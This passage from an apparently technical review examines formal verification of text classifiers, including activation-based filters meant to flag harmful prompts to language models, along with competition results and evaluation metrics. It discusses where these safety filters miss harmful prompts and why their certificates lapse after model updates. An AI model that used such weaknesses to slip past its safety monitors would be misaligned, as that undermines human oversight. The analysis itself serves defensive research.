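Kezins and colleagues tried both a single box around all 10,000 activations and separate boxes around clusters of them. They used two thresholds for each classifier: one that balances missed prompts against false alarms, and a cautious one equal to the lowest score among 100 harmful test prompts. The solver returned SAT in every configuration, meaning that a counterexample exists. They conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes" and that red-teaming, in which people or programs try to break a system, cannot replace verification.

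The paper's appendix contains a simpler explanation:

| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Cautious threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

Each classifier misses at least one of the prompts used to draw the box. The single box contains that prompt's activation, so it has to fail, and calculating z_min adds nothing to this result. Kezins and colleagues say the low scores confirm that the counterexamples are not artefacts of the boxes. The low scores do show that the classifiers make real mistakes, but running the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts, which drawing the boxes already required, would have found them.

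The failures were also predictable from the test results. At the balanced threshold, BERT missed 14 of the 100 harmful test prompts and GPT-2 missed 15, which suggests that each would miss well over 1,000 of 10,000 similar prompts. The cautious threshold catches all 100 by design, but a new prompt from the same source has about a 1% chance of scoring below the lowest of 100 others, so this threshold would probably miss roughly 100 of 10,000.

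The conclusion is less certain for the clusters. The clustering method can leave outliers out of every cluster, and these may include the misclassified prompts. A cluster's box could therefore fail just because of an empty corner. Kezins and colleagues report one verdict per configuration, not the number of boxes that failed. A more informative experiment would leave out the misclassified prompts, redraw the boxes and count how many pass. Each box that passed would guarantee the right label for every unseen prompt whose activation falls inside it, which testing cannot do.

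A box drawn around known harmful prompts may contain few new ones. When Kezins and colleagues drew the single Llama box from 9,900 harmful prompts, it contained only 23% of the 100 they had held back. They attribute this to widely scattered representations of harm, but the number of dimensions probably accounts for much of it. On any one coordinate, a new prompt has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the other 9,900. If the 4,096 coordinates were independent, only 44% of new prompts would fall inside the box, even if Llama represented harm as compactly as other models do.

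### Probabilistic coverage

Kezins and colleagues also described the harmful activations with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions. If an activation follows a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then z is also normal, with mean m = w·μ + b and variance s² = wᵀΣw. The probability that the classifier flags it is

1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − m)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 2, s = 1 and τ = 0.8, this is 73%. For a mixture, one takes the weighted average over its components, and Kezins and colleagues call the result certified coverage. The table compares it with the results on their test set of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts.

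| Classifier and threshold | Certified coverage | Harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| GPT-2, balanced | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 80% | 100 | 3 |
| BERT, cautious | 100% | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2, cautious | 98% | 100 | 83 |

If the mixture described harmful prompts correctly, coverage would equal the share of them that the classifier catches. For BERT, coverage is 55%, but the classifier catches 86% of the 100 test prompts, a gap far larger than chance would explain. Either the activations do not follow the fitted distribution, or the test prompts differ from the 10,000 used to fit it. Llama also ranks first on the test set but second on coverage. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues had to ignore correlations between coordinates, which can make the estimated spread of z too large or too small.

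The mixture is also unnecessary, because only the distribution of z matters and each of the 10,000 prompts provides a value of z. Counting the values above the threshold would estimate the detection rate with a standard error of at most half a percentage point, without any assumption about bell shapes. The coverage figures are therefore estimates that depend on a model of the data, not certificates, which would require a proof with a stated chance of error.

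The last two rows also show that a filter can reach high coverage by flagging most prompts, including benign ones. BERT reaches 100% coverage but flags 59 of 100 benign prompts, and GPT-2 reaches 98% but flags 83.

As with ANTONIO, even if a box passed verification, the transformer would remain unverified, and the certificate would no longer hold once the transformer changed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the proof covers 4,097 parameters out of eight billion. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) likewise notes that monitors that read activations are tied to one version of the model. Erase-and-check instead runs the whole filter on the original request, so its guarantee applies to text.

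## How verification for text compares with verification for images

Researchers who certify image classifiers mostly use the same few datasets and perturbation radii, so readers can compare methods directly. There is no such convention for text. The table compares the two fields.

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Usual perturbation set | an ε-ball around the pixel values | word lists, edit distances, balls around word vectors, boxes around sentence vectors |
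| Members that need another label | very rare at the usual radii | depends on the list or paraphraser; often disputed |
| Largest network in the 2026 competition | 138 million parameters | about 4,000 parameters |
| Largest models under smoothing | classifiers for full-size photographs | filters built on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o |
| Shared tests | CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255 | IMDB is common, but the perturbation sets differ |
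| File formats | ONNX and VNN-LIB | the same, for small classifiers of sentence vectors |
| Benchmarks in the 2026 competition | at least ten | one |
| Safety-critical uses tested | traffic signs, aircraft taxiing | chatbot disclosure, medical queries |

### Certified accuracy on photographs

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet, the other collection, has 200 classes. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph may change by up to eight brightness steps, about 3% of the full range. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image networks with MTL-IBP, a method that combines the loss under attack with the worst-case loss from interval bounds. Ladner and colleagues describe these networks as state of the art. α,β-CROWN then tried to certify each network on 10,000 test photographs, with up to 1,000 seconds per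 photograph.

| Photographs and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
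| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255 the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one may be more robust, because the verifier reached its time limit on some photographs without deciding them. If all the undecided photographs were robust, the standard network would reach 72.62% and the wide one 74.61%. At 8/255 few photographs are undecided, so the standard network's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.49% and 36.83%.

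Networks trained for certification at 8/255 classify about 57% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while ordinary networks classify well over 90%. The convolutional network of Jia and colleagues lost only eight points of accuracy on IMDB film reviews, and its certified accuracy was 74.2%. These results don't show that text is the easier problem, because guessing gives 50% on IMDB and 10% on CIFAR-10, and nobody has a way to determine how many synonym swaps are as severe as a change of eight brightness steps.

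Randomised smoothing works on much larger photographs. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, for every change with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.5. They added noise to each photograph, removed it with a diffusion model and classified the result. Self-denoised smoothing later took a similar approach to text by filling in masked words. The 71% figure is four years old, so the current record is probably higher.

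If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a typical ImageNet input, moves each number by about a third of one brightness step. A change of the same length could also move a single colour value by half its range.

### Parameters are a poor measure of difficulty

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties that the organisers submitted for VGG-16, some of which allowed a single pixel to change and others all of them. VGG-16 has more parameters than BERT and exceeds the limit of tens of millions that Casadio and colleagues gave for this verifier, so BERT's parameter count alone does not rule out verifying it.

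Architecture seems to matter more. The competition also includes two vision transformers, which read an image as a series of patches. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, roughly a two-thousandth as many as VGG-16. With ε at only 1/255 and 100 seconds per photograph, α,β-CROWN certified 123 of 200 cases. The competition reports show 84 proofs in 2024, 125 in 2025 and 123 in 2026, so progress has stalled since the large gain in 2025.

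The two sets of results are not a controlled comparison. The α,β-CROWN team had removed photographs that a simple verifier could certify or for which an attack found a counterexample, so the transformer cases are harder than average. The VGG-16 properties were not selected in this way, and a proof for a tiny shift would be little evidence of robustness to a shift of 8/255. Still, the difficulty with small vision transformers matches what Shi and colleagues found for text, where the proven radius shrank quickly as they added layers. Following that work, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the vision transformers' division by each vector's standard deviation with a step that is easier to bound.

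Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. This result warrants caution because most known counterexamples had been removed from the benchmark, so a false proof would probably go undetected, and because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

Text verification lags behind image verification mainly in deterministic proofs. It does not lag in smoothing, which researchers have applied to text classifiers built on models with billions of parameters.

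### Six choices behind every text result

Casadio and colleagues compared earlier studies and identified a common procedure with six stages. The researcher chooses a dataset, a way of altering its sentences, an embedding, a shape for the regions, a training method and a verifier. Any of these choices can change the score.

Casadio and colleagues list nine earlier approaches in their description of the competition's text benchmark. They say that each used parts of this procedure differently, which made the results hard to compare or audit. The most common dataset was IMDB, whose film reviews have no clear connection with safety. Four of the nine approaches appear below, followed by Casadio and colleagues' own work.

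| Study | Dataset | Alterations | Embedding | Regions | Training | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia | IMDB, SNLI | synonyms for every word | adjusted word vectors | one box per word | certified | IBP |
| Huang | SST, AG News | up to three synonyms or typos | word or character vectors | stretched single-swap points | certified | IBP |
| Ko | questions sorted by type of answer | shift of one word vector | word vectors | ε-balls | ordinary | planes found by search |
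| Shi | SST, Yelp | shift of one or two word vectors | word vectors in a transformer | ε-balls | ordinary | linear relaxation |
| Casadio | R-U-A-Robot, Medical | typos, word changes, paraphrases | Sentence-BERT | rotated boxes per sentence | adversarial | Marabou, α,β-CROWN and others |

The most similar pairs of papers share about three choices of method. Jia and Huang use the same kind of training and the same verifier, and both start from vectors for small units of text. Ko and Shi both let single word vectors move within a ball, and both verify networks trained in the ordinary way. Huang and Shi share only the SST sentences. The method of Casadio and colleagues doesn't exactly match any of the other four at any stage. Their typos include repeated characters, which change the length of the text, so they follow different rules from Huang's.

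Jia et al. and Huang et al. both trained convolutional networks with interval bounds to withstand synonym swaps, and both networks classified between 81% and 82% of unaltered texts correctly. Huang et al. report that 76.5% of SST sentences kept the right label under every permitted swap, while Jia et al. certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews. The 2.3-point difference doesn't establish that Huang et al.'s method is better, because the two figures come from different datasets.

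However, the two results differ in ways that nobody can correct for by calculation. Huang's sentences had at most 5,136 variants each, while the median IMDB review had 10³¹. That should make Jia's task harder, but the verdict also appears in many places in a long review, which should make it easier. The two studies drew up their synonym lists separately, which could shift the result either way. The 76.5% is the exact robust accuracy, found by trying every variant, while the 74.2% is a lower bound that a tighter verifier might raise.

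Running both methods on one perturbation set would give a ranking, but the ranking might depend on the set. Huang's method multiplies the shift from each single swap by the number of swaps allowed. If all 200 words of a review may change, it would multiply each shift by 200 and probably prove nothing. Jia's boxes cannot use a limit on the number of swaps, so in a test that allowed only three, the method would attempt to prove far more than required. A shared benchmark would therefore need several perturbation sets, just as image researchers report results at both 2/255 and 8/255.

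### The competition and its text benchmark

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, each made up of networks, properties to prove and time limits. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines that cost the same. Since 2024, the tool developers have voted on which benchmarks enter the main track, and the others form an extended track.

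In each benchmark the best tool receives 100 points and the others a proportional share. A benchmark therefore has the same weight whether it contains 12 properties or 1,080. Ladner and colleagues list 30 benchmarks for 2026, with 3,618 properties in total.

The competition added its first text benchmark, safeNLP, in 2024. Casadio and colleagues built it from their datasets of identity questions and medical queries. Each box covers the typos, word changes and Vicuna paraphrases of one sentence. The benchmark uses two of their small classifiers, one for each dataset, with about 4,000 parameters each, although a summary table in the 2026 report lists only one network. Each year's benchmark contains 1,080 boxes, and in 2026 the tools had 20 seconds for each.

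The table shows the share of boxes that each tool settled correctly, with the number of penalised answers in brackets. A dash means the tool has no listed score for that year.

| Tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 100% |
| PyRAT | 79.9% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| NeuralSAT | – | 99.1% | 89.2% (86) |
| Bright | – | – | 86.8% |
| NNV | 30.6% | 32.2% | 83.2% |
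| CORA | 49.5% | 90.9% (1) | 83.1% |
| nnenum | 89.2% (1) | 90.4% | 77.9% (54) |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 76.2% |
| n2v | – | – | 74.5% |
| ACT | – | – | 67.0% |
| SobolBox | – | 93.5% (21) | 18.8% |
| Agate | – | – | 15.0% (661) |
| Marabou | 62.5% (402) | – | – |
| NeVer2 | 58.1% | – | – |

α,β-CROWN has settled every box since the first year, so safeNLP cannot measure any further progress by the leading tool. It often needs well under a second. For one of the harder boxes in 2026 it took 6.3 seconds and Vibecheck took 7.8, while no other tool finished. Vibecheck came second in the whole competition. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

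A box counts as settled if the verifier either proves it robust or finds a counterexample. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 boxes, but it proved only 418 (38.7%) robust and found counterexamples in the other 662. The robust share was 39.0% in 2024 and 40.1% in 2025. These shares fit the earlier results of Casadio and colleagues for boxes that combine all the alterations, where the best verifiability was 21.9% for identity questions and 73.5% for medical queries. At those rates, a sample with about one third medical boxes and the rest identity questions would give 39%.

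Unlike those earlier results, the competition's results leave no box undecided. Every box that α,β-CROWN could not prove contains a vector that the classifier gets wrong, though because of the embedding gap, that vector may not correspond to any sentence.

### What the simple tools show

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries linear relaxation, and stops if neither works. On safeNLP it found all 662 counterexamples. A quick attack would therefore have given the exact share of robust boxes, but confirming that it was exact required the proofs.

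SuperSimple proved only 161 of the 418 robust boxes. The other 257 needed a tool that splits the problem into cases or uses tighter bounds, even though the network has a single hidden layer. SuperSimple did much worse on the certified image networks, where it proved none of the 60 selected cases and found counterexamples in 11. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60 and found the same number of counterexamples.

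These percentages don't show that text is easier to verify. Kaulen chose the image cases to include many slow or unsolved ones, whereas Casadio and colleagues drew their boxes at random. The safeNLP classifier is also tiny. The query leaves out the encoder, so solving the benchmark requires nothing specific to language.

The competition grew from 20 benchmarks in 2024 to 25 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, but it has not added another that is known to use text. One new benchmark, smart_turn_multimodal_2026, might include speech or text, but the organisers had not received a description of it. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties.

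### Wrong answers on safeNLP

Casadio and colleagues found that the share of medical boxes Marabou proved was 6.2 percentage points lower than α,β-CROWN's. The most likely explanation seemed to be that Marabou ran out of time, but its results in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) suggest another.

That year α,β-CROWN proved 421 boxes robust and found counterexamples in 659, without a penalty. Marabou proved 300 and found valid counterexamples in 375. Of the remaining 405 boxes, 121 were robust and 284 were not. Marabou received penalties on 402 of them, including at least 118 of the robust ones. A tool receives a penalty on a robust box only if it reports a violation without a valid counterexample, so Marabou reported violations in these robust boxes where none existed. If the version that Casadio and colleagues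 used had the same fault, it could explain the missing proofs, but their settings may have differed.

The rules for checking answers can greatly affect a tool's results. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) scored every tool twice, once with no numerical tolerance and once with a small one. SobolBox, whose proofs are unsound, declared 816 safeNLP boxes robust. The scoring without tolerance accepted 795 of these answers, while the scoring with tolerance accepted only 413. With the tolerance, the tool's share of correct answers fell from 93.5% to 58.1%, and its safeNLP score from 64.4 to zero.

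The first scoring must have been wrong, because for α,β-CROWN it counted 795 boxes as robust and 647 as violated, which is 362 more than the total number of boxes. It therefore counted at least 362 boxes as both. The likely cause is rounding, if many counterexamples met the conditions only approximately and so could not refute a proof of robustness.

In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly inside the box. A point even slightly outside it does not refute the stated property. NeuralSAT's penalties on safeNLP rose from 0 to 86, although its developers list the same version of the code for both years, so the stricter check probably caused most of them. Agate's 661 penalties came instead from a late bug in the program that wrote out its counterexamples.

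### What the file formats can express

The competition uses common file formats, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the query. The first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed in what they accepted. VNN-LIB 2.0, by Roy and colleagues, has a formal grammar, data types and ready-made parsers. In 2026, every benchmark in the main track came in both versions of VNN-LIB.

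For text, the most useful addition is probably linear conditions that connect several inputs. In the earlier example with "good", "fine" and "nice", where the score is x + y − 0.8, the proof failed only because of an empty corner of the box. All three words satisfy

x + y ≥ 0.9.

Adding this condition removes the corner and raises the lowest possible score to 0.1, which proves the property. The same kind of condition can describe a rotated box, or require that the weights in a weighted average sum to 1. With the older format, researchers had to build such relations into the network. For example, one team added a connection that copied the inputs to the output so that they could compare a controller's output with a linear formula.

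The new version can also refer to several networks, or to the same network several times. An operator who updates a chatbot filter could check whether the old and new classifiers ever disagree on an input inside a box. Welbl and colleagues' property, that confidence must not rise when words are removed, also compares two runs of one network. Four of the 2026 benchmarks exist only in the new version. Two of them concern aircraft collision avoidance, and their names suggest that they test whether networks are equivalent and whether an output always moves in the expected direction.

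A list of synonyms is still awkward to express in the competition's format, where a property's input conditions are alternatives, each of which may be a box. A file can list the 64 variants of "Are you a robot?" as 64 alternatives, but it cannot list 10³¹ variants of a film review. One large box with a separate range for each word vector would cover them all, but it would again include the empty corners. Conditions such as x + y ≥ 0.9 can cut off some corners, but they cannot remove the space between the words.

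The new format does not make it easier to check a claim that no counterexample exists. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs of such claims as a longer-term goal.

### Safety-critical uses and standards

Many of the competition's benchmarks come from engineering. ACAS Xu, the oldest well-known example, consists of 45 small networks that recommend turns to help aircraft avoid collisions. Three tools settled all 186 of its properties in 2026. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last and described formal verification as a step towards approval by aviation authorities.

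Networks built for safety-critical tasks can still lack robustness. The traffic-sign benchmark tests networks whose weights are limited to +1 or −1 to save energy, and it permits brightness shifts of 1 to 15 steps. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 cases and left the other nine unresolved, and no tool proved any case robust.

Casadio and colleagues justify the text benchmark safeNLP by pointing to European legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and to the harm that bad medical advice can cause. Both risks are real, but safeNLP's properties are less directly connected to them than the ACAS Xu properties are to aircraft collisions. An ACAS Xu input consists of five measurements, such as the other aircraft's distance, so an engineer can tell directly which situations a verified region covers. A safeNLP region is defined by 30 compressed coordinates,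 and nobody can tell from those which questions it contains.

ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, an international standard on assessing the robustness of neural networks, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties. A common procedure makes verification easier to repeat and audit. However, the standard does not specify which synonyms belong in S(x), so two chatbot operators could both follow it carefully and still produce certificates that cannot be compared.

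### The ε-ball is also a convention

The image ε-ball leaves out most of the pictures that people would regard as the same, just as a synonym list leaves out most paraphrases. A person will hardly notice if a picture moves one pixel to the left, but at a sharp edge between black and white, the move changes a colour value by 255 steps, and a ball of radius 8/255 allows only eight. Making the whole picture nine steps brighter also takes it outside the ball.

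A large enough ball also contains pictures that need different labels. At ε = 1/2, every ball contains the same uniform grey image, because no colour value is more than half the range from the middle. No classifier could be correct and robust on both a ship and a frog at that radius. Image researchers avoid this problem by choosing small radii, often 8/255 by convention.

Some image benchmarks try to capture more meaningful changes, and they run into difficulties also found in text verification. MetaRoom tests whether a classifier of indoor objects keeps its answer when the camera moves. It computes the range of values each pixel takes during the movement and combines these ranges into a box. The box also contains pictures that no camera position would produce, which is the empty-corner problem again. α,β-CROWN verified 93 of the 100 cases, but the permitted movements are only around a hundredth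 of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree.

Another benchmark uses a generative model to slant handwritten digits. The verified region is a ball in the model's vector space, much like a region of sentence vectors. Unlike in the text case, the generative model turns every vector in the ball into an image that a person can inspect, and it is part of the network that the tool verifies. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 cases and proved 64 of them. A similar benchmark for text would need a model that turns vectors into sentences and is small enough to verify. Even then, the step from continuous numbers to separate words would be hard to handle.

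Text researchers could therefore close part of the gap with computer vision by agreeing on a standard benchmark. They could publish one dataset with fixed synonym lists and two or three limits on the number of word swaps, and report every method's results at each limit. Scores would then be comparable, and the lists would be no more arbitrary than the 8/255 limit on pixel changes used for images.

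The rest of the gap arises because it is harder to check that altered text keeps its meaning. If each pixel value in a photograph of a frog can change by at most 8/255 of its range, a person can look at a few altered versions and be fairly confident that the others still show a frog. Finding twenty word swaps in a review harmless does not justify the same confidence about the twenty-first, which may change the meaning by replacing "worst" with "toughest".

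## What a verification report should measure

Papers that use the same benchmark can be compared only if they also report the same measures. Casadio and colleagues propose that text verification papers report the volume, generalisability and embedding error of the verified regions as well as verifiability. Their own results are detailed enough to test these measures, and some of the figures show less than they seem to.

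### Accuracy, precision and recall

Accuracy is the share of test messages that the classifier labels correctly. For a filter in front of a chatbot this is not enough, because missing a critical message costs more than a false alarm. Let TP be the number of critical messages that the filter flags, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of harmless messages it flags. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

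A footnote in the paper by Casadio and colleagues swaps the definitions of precision and recall, but the slip doesn't seem to affect their results. Adversarial training in regions around critical messages should make a classifier flag more messages, which tends to raise recall and lower precision, and the reported figures changed in those directions. For identity questions, recall on the test set rose from 91.29% to 98.94% and precision fell from 95.68% to 85.07%.

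High recall alone is weak evidence that a classifier works well. With the largest encoder, an adversarially trained classifier reached 99.80% recall on identity questions but only 60.18% precision. About half the messages in the dataset are identity questions, so a filter that flagged every message would have 100% recall and about 50% precision.

Precision also depends on how common critical messages are. When the two classes are equally common, a recall of 98.94% and a precision of 85.07% imply that the filter flags about 17% of harmless messages. If only one message in a hundred asked about identity, the same classifier's precision would fall to about 5%. A report should therefore also give the share of harmless messages flagged, which does not depend on how common each class is.

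Publishing the counts would prevent confusion over definitions. Kezins and colleagues report that a box around GPT-2's activations contained 83 of 100 unseen harmful prompts, with 56% precision. They describe precision as the share of benign prompts that stay outside the box, which is usually called specificity. The 56% figure means that 44 of the 100 benign prompts were inside the box under their description, but about 65 under the usual definition of precision.

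### Verifiability and certified accuracy

Suppose a verifier receives l regions S₁, …, Sₗ, each with an intended label. Let vᵢ be 1 if it proves that the classifier gives the whole of Sᵢ that label, and 0 otherwise. Then

verifiability = (v₁ + … + vₗ) / l.

Certified accuracy is a similar average over n test texts:

certified accuracy = (number of texts with the right label and a proof for all of S(x)) / n.

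A region around a sentence contains that sentence, so proving that the classifier labels the whole region correctly also proves that it labels the sentence correctly. Verifiability would equal certified accuracy if the regions surrounded test sentences from every class, but in the published results they surround only training sentences of the critical class. A classifier that assigns every input to the critical class would have 100% verifiability on those regions but only 50% certified accuracy on a balanced test set.

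Certified accuracy at a single limit doesn't show how quickly it falls as more changes to the text are allowed. LipsLev's certified accuracy on news articles, for example, fell by almost two thirds when the limit rose from one character edit to two. Papers should report certified accuracy at several limits, and always on texts not used in training.

Both measures also depend on the verifier, and changing the verifier can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Casadio and colleagues trained one medical classifier on ε-cubes and another on boxes around Polyjuice's paraphrases, then tried to verify the paraphrase boxes for each. ERAN proved 59.76% of them for the cube-trained classifier and 57.36% for the box-trained one. Marabou proved 66.22% and 82.24% respectively, so using ERAN alone would have led to choosing the wrong training method.

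### Undecided cases

A region without a proof may contain a counterexample, or the verifier may have given up. Verifiability counts both as failures. If a report separates them, readers can bound the true share of robust regions:

share proved ≤ share robust ≤ share proved + share undecided.

The competition report by Kaulen and colleagues lists proofs, counterexamples and incorrect answers separately. It also shows why a report should explain its time limit. Each text region had a limit of 20 seconds, but the tools took between 0.9 and 14.2 seconds to start. Without the organisers' adjustment for this delay, the slowest tool to start would have had less than six seconds for the proof.

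A report should also state the tolerance and the software used to check counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. When the organisers accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the number of incorrect answers in the main track rose from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV.

### Generalisability and the ε-cube trade-off

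A verifier can prove a region that contains no sentence except the original. Generalisability is meant to detect this. Take a collection V of embedded sentences that should have the same label as the regions. Then

generalisability = (number of vectors in V that lie in at least one region) / (number of vectors in V).

Casadio and colleagues drew ε-cubes of two sizes around the vectors of their training sentences and counted how many reworded sentences fell inside. They used classifiers without adversarial training. A dash marks a figure they do not report.

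| Dataset and ε | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | Reworded sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 0.005 | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Medical, 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| R-U-A-Robot, 0.005 | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| R-U-A-Robot, 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |

The 989 small medical cubes contained 10 of 11,209 reworded sentences. Almost all of these proofs therefore cover only one known sentence each, which could have been checked by running the classifier once.

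Some trade-off between covering more sentences and verifying more cubes is unavoidable. Each large cube contains the small cube around the same sentence, so enlarging the cubes can only add sentences and make the property harder to satisfy. But how steeply the verified percentage falls depends partly on the verifier. For the large medical cubes, ERAN verifies 5.00% and Marabou verifies 37.96%, so the decline appears much steeper with ERAN.

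A report should directly count the sentences in proved regions, because neither column shows how many sentences the proofs protect. For the small medical cubes, the share is at most 0.09%. If the large cubes that Marabou proved contain a typical number of sentences, they protect roughly 11%, over a hundred times as many, even though verifiability is much lower in that setting. The 11% is an estimate because proved cubes may contain fewer sentences than the others, and neighbouring cubes can overlap.

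Semantic regions contained more reworded sentences than cubes did, though not always by much. Boxes around word changes contained 47.67% of the reworded identity questions, compared with 38.47% for cubes of almost the same volume. Boxes around Polyjuice's paraphrases contained 28.74% of the reworded medical queries, only 28 sentences more than the large cubes. The main advantage of the paraphrase boxes was that Marabou verified more of them, 61.57% compared with 37.96% of the cubes.

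Casadio and colleagues describe the 47.67% as the share of new sentences in verified boxes, but the count includes boxes that no verifier proved robust. Even after adversarial training on these boxes, Marabou proved only 45.12% of them robust. The share of sentences in proved boxes was therefore probably closer to 22%, and about 24% for the medical paraphrase boxes.

### Volume

The volume of a box in m dimensions is the product of its side lengths:

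volume = (u₁ − l₁) × … × (uₘ − lₘ).

In 30 dimensions, small differences in side length produce large differences in volume. Doubling every side of a box multiplies its volume by about a billion, and a box with no width in one dimension has zero volume. The paraphrase boxes have on average 201 times the volume of the large ε-cubes, but a cube of that volume would have sides only 19% longer than those of the ε-cubes.

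Volume is also a poor guide to how many sentences a region contains. Together, the boxes around word changes fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the box around the whole training set, yet they contain nearly half of the reworded identity questions. (The paper labels 6 × 10⁻²³ as a percentage, but it is a fraction.) A single shrunken box around all the identity questions has about 10¹⁹ times the volume of a typical word-change box, but it contains only three percentage points more of the reworded questions than all the word-change boxes together. ERAN could not verify this larger box.

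The m-th root of the volume is easier to interpret, because it gives the side length of a cube with the same volume. This length is 0.10 for the word-change boxes and 0.72 for the box around the training set. Even this number is comparable only between regions that use the same encoder and number of dimensions.

### Embedding error

A region meant for identity questions may contain the vector of an insult. Let V now be a collection of embedded sentences from the other class. Then

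embedding error = (number of regions that contain at least one vector from V) / (number of regions).

Casadio and colleagues apply this measure only to verified regions, as their results confirm. They found 27 unwanted rewordings for an ordinary classifier and 72 for an adversarially trained one. The boxes were the same for both classifiers, so the difference must come from which boxes Marabou verified.

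This choice makes the measure hard to interpret. If a proved region contains an unwanted sentence, the classifier necessarily mislabels that sentence. A classifier that labelled every sentence in V correctly would have an embedding error of zero even if the encoder placed the two classes on top of each other, because any region containing an unwanted sentence would fail verification. Counting unwanted sentences in all regions, proved or not, would measure the quality of the regions, while counting them only in proved regions shows which mistakes the certificates guarantee.

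The error is also almost certain to be low when very few regions are verified. With the 1.3-billion-parameter encoder and ordinary training, the error for identity questions was 0%, but Marabou verified only 0.34% of the regions, or about ten.

### Whether the alterations are valid

Perturbation validity is the share of altered texts for which people still consider the original label correct. It applies to any certificate whose perturbation set comes from edits or paraphrases. A report should give the number of judges, their instructions and how closely they agreed. When two annotators checked the rule-based changes to identity questions, one rated 57% perfectly grammatical and the other 8%, because only the second counted spelling mistakes as errors.

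Automatic measures take less effort but can miss a change of meaning. ROUGE-N compares sequences of N words. Its precision is the share of the new sentence's sequences that also occur in the original, and its recall is the share of the original's sequences that also occur in the new sentence. Changing "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee" gives a ROUGE-1 precision of 80% and a recall of 100%, although it reverses the meaning. Good paraphrases often score much lower because they use different words.

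Casadio and colleagues report an average ROUGE precision of 0.500 for single words in Vicuna's paraphrases of identity questions, and 0.557 for pairs of words. A pair can match only if both of its words do, so precision should be lower for pairs, except in texts with many repeated words. The figures are therefore probably miscalculated. For the paraphrases that remain after filtering by cosine similarity, precision falls as expected, from 0.568 for single words to 0.342 for pairs.

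### Confidence level and number of copies

A certificate from randomised smoothing depends on a lower bound for the probability of the winning label. If k of n random copies receive that label, the exact bound p is the solution of

P(at least k successes in n trials, each with probability p) = α,

where α is the permitted chance of error. Fewer copies give a lower bound and often a smaller certificate. In the earlier example of a 20-word sentence with 18 words masked, agreement among 4,780 of 5,000 copies was just enough to certify five replaced words. If 478 of 500 agree, the share is the same but the bound falls from about 0.95 to about 0.94, and the certificate covers only four.

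Casadio and colleagues write that a probabilistic verifier typically has a 0.01% chance of issuing a false certificate. Their table of smoothing papers lists values for this chance, α, from 0.1% to 5%, which is 10 to 500 times higher. A researcher can keep the chance of any false certificate among N texts below α by using α/N for each text.

Smoothing also leaves some texts undecided, because it issues no certificate when the vote is too close. A report should count these texts separately from those the smoothed classifier mislabels.

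### A sample report

The table collects Casadio and colleagues' results for their most verifiable classifiers. Both use the 22-million-parameter encoder and adversarial training on the boxes to be verified. The boxes surround typos, word changes and Vicuna's paraphrases, filtered by cosine similarity. Marabou verifies the classifiers.

| Measure | R-U-A-Robot | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and precision, test messages | 98.94%, 85.07% | 97.17%, 93.13% |
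| Recall and precision, reworded test messages | 94.12%, 82.89% | 94.93%, 92.51% |
| Verifiability | 21.89% | 73.47% |
| Counterexamples, undecided cases, time limit | not reported | not reported |
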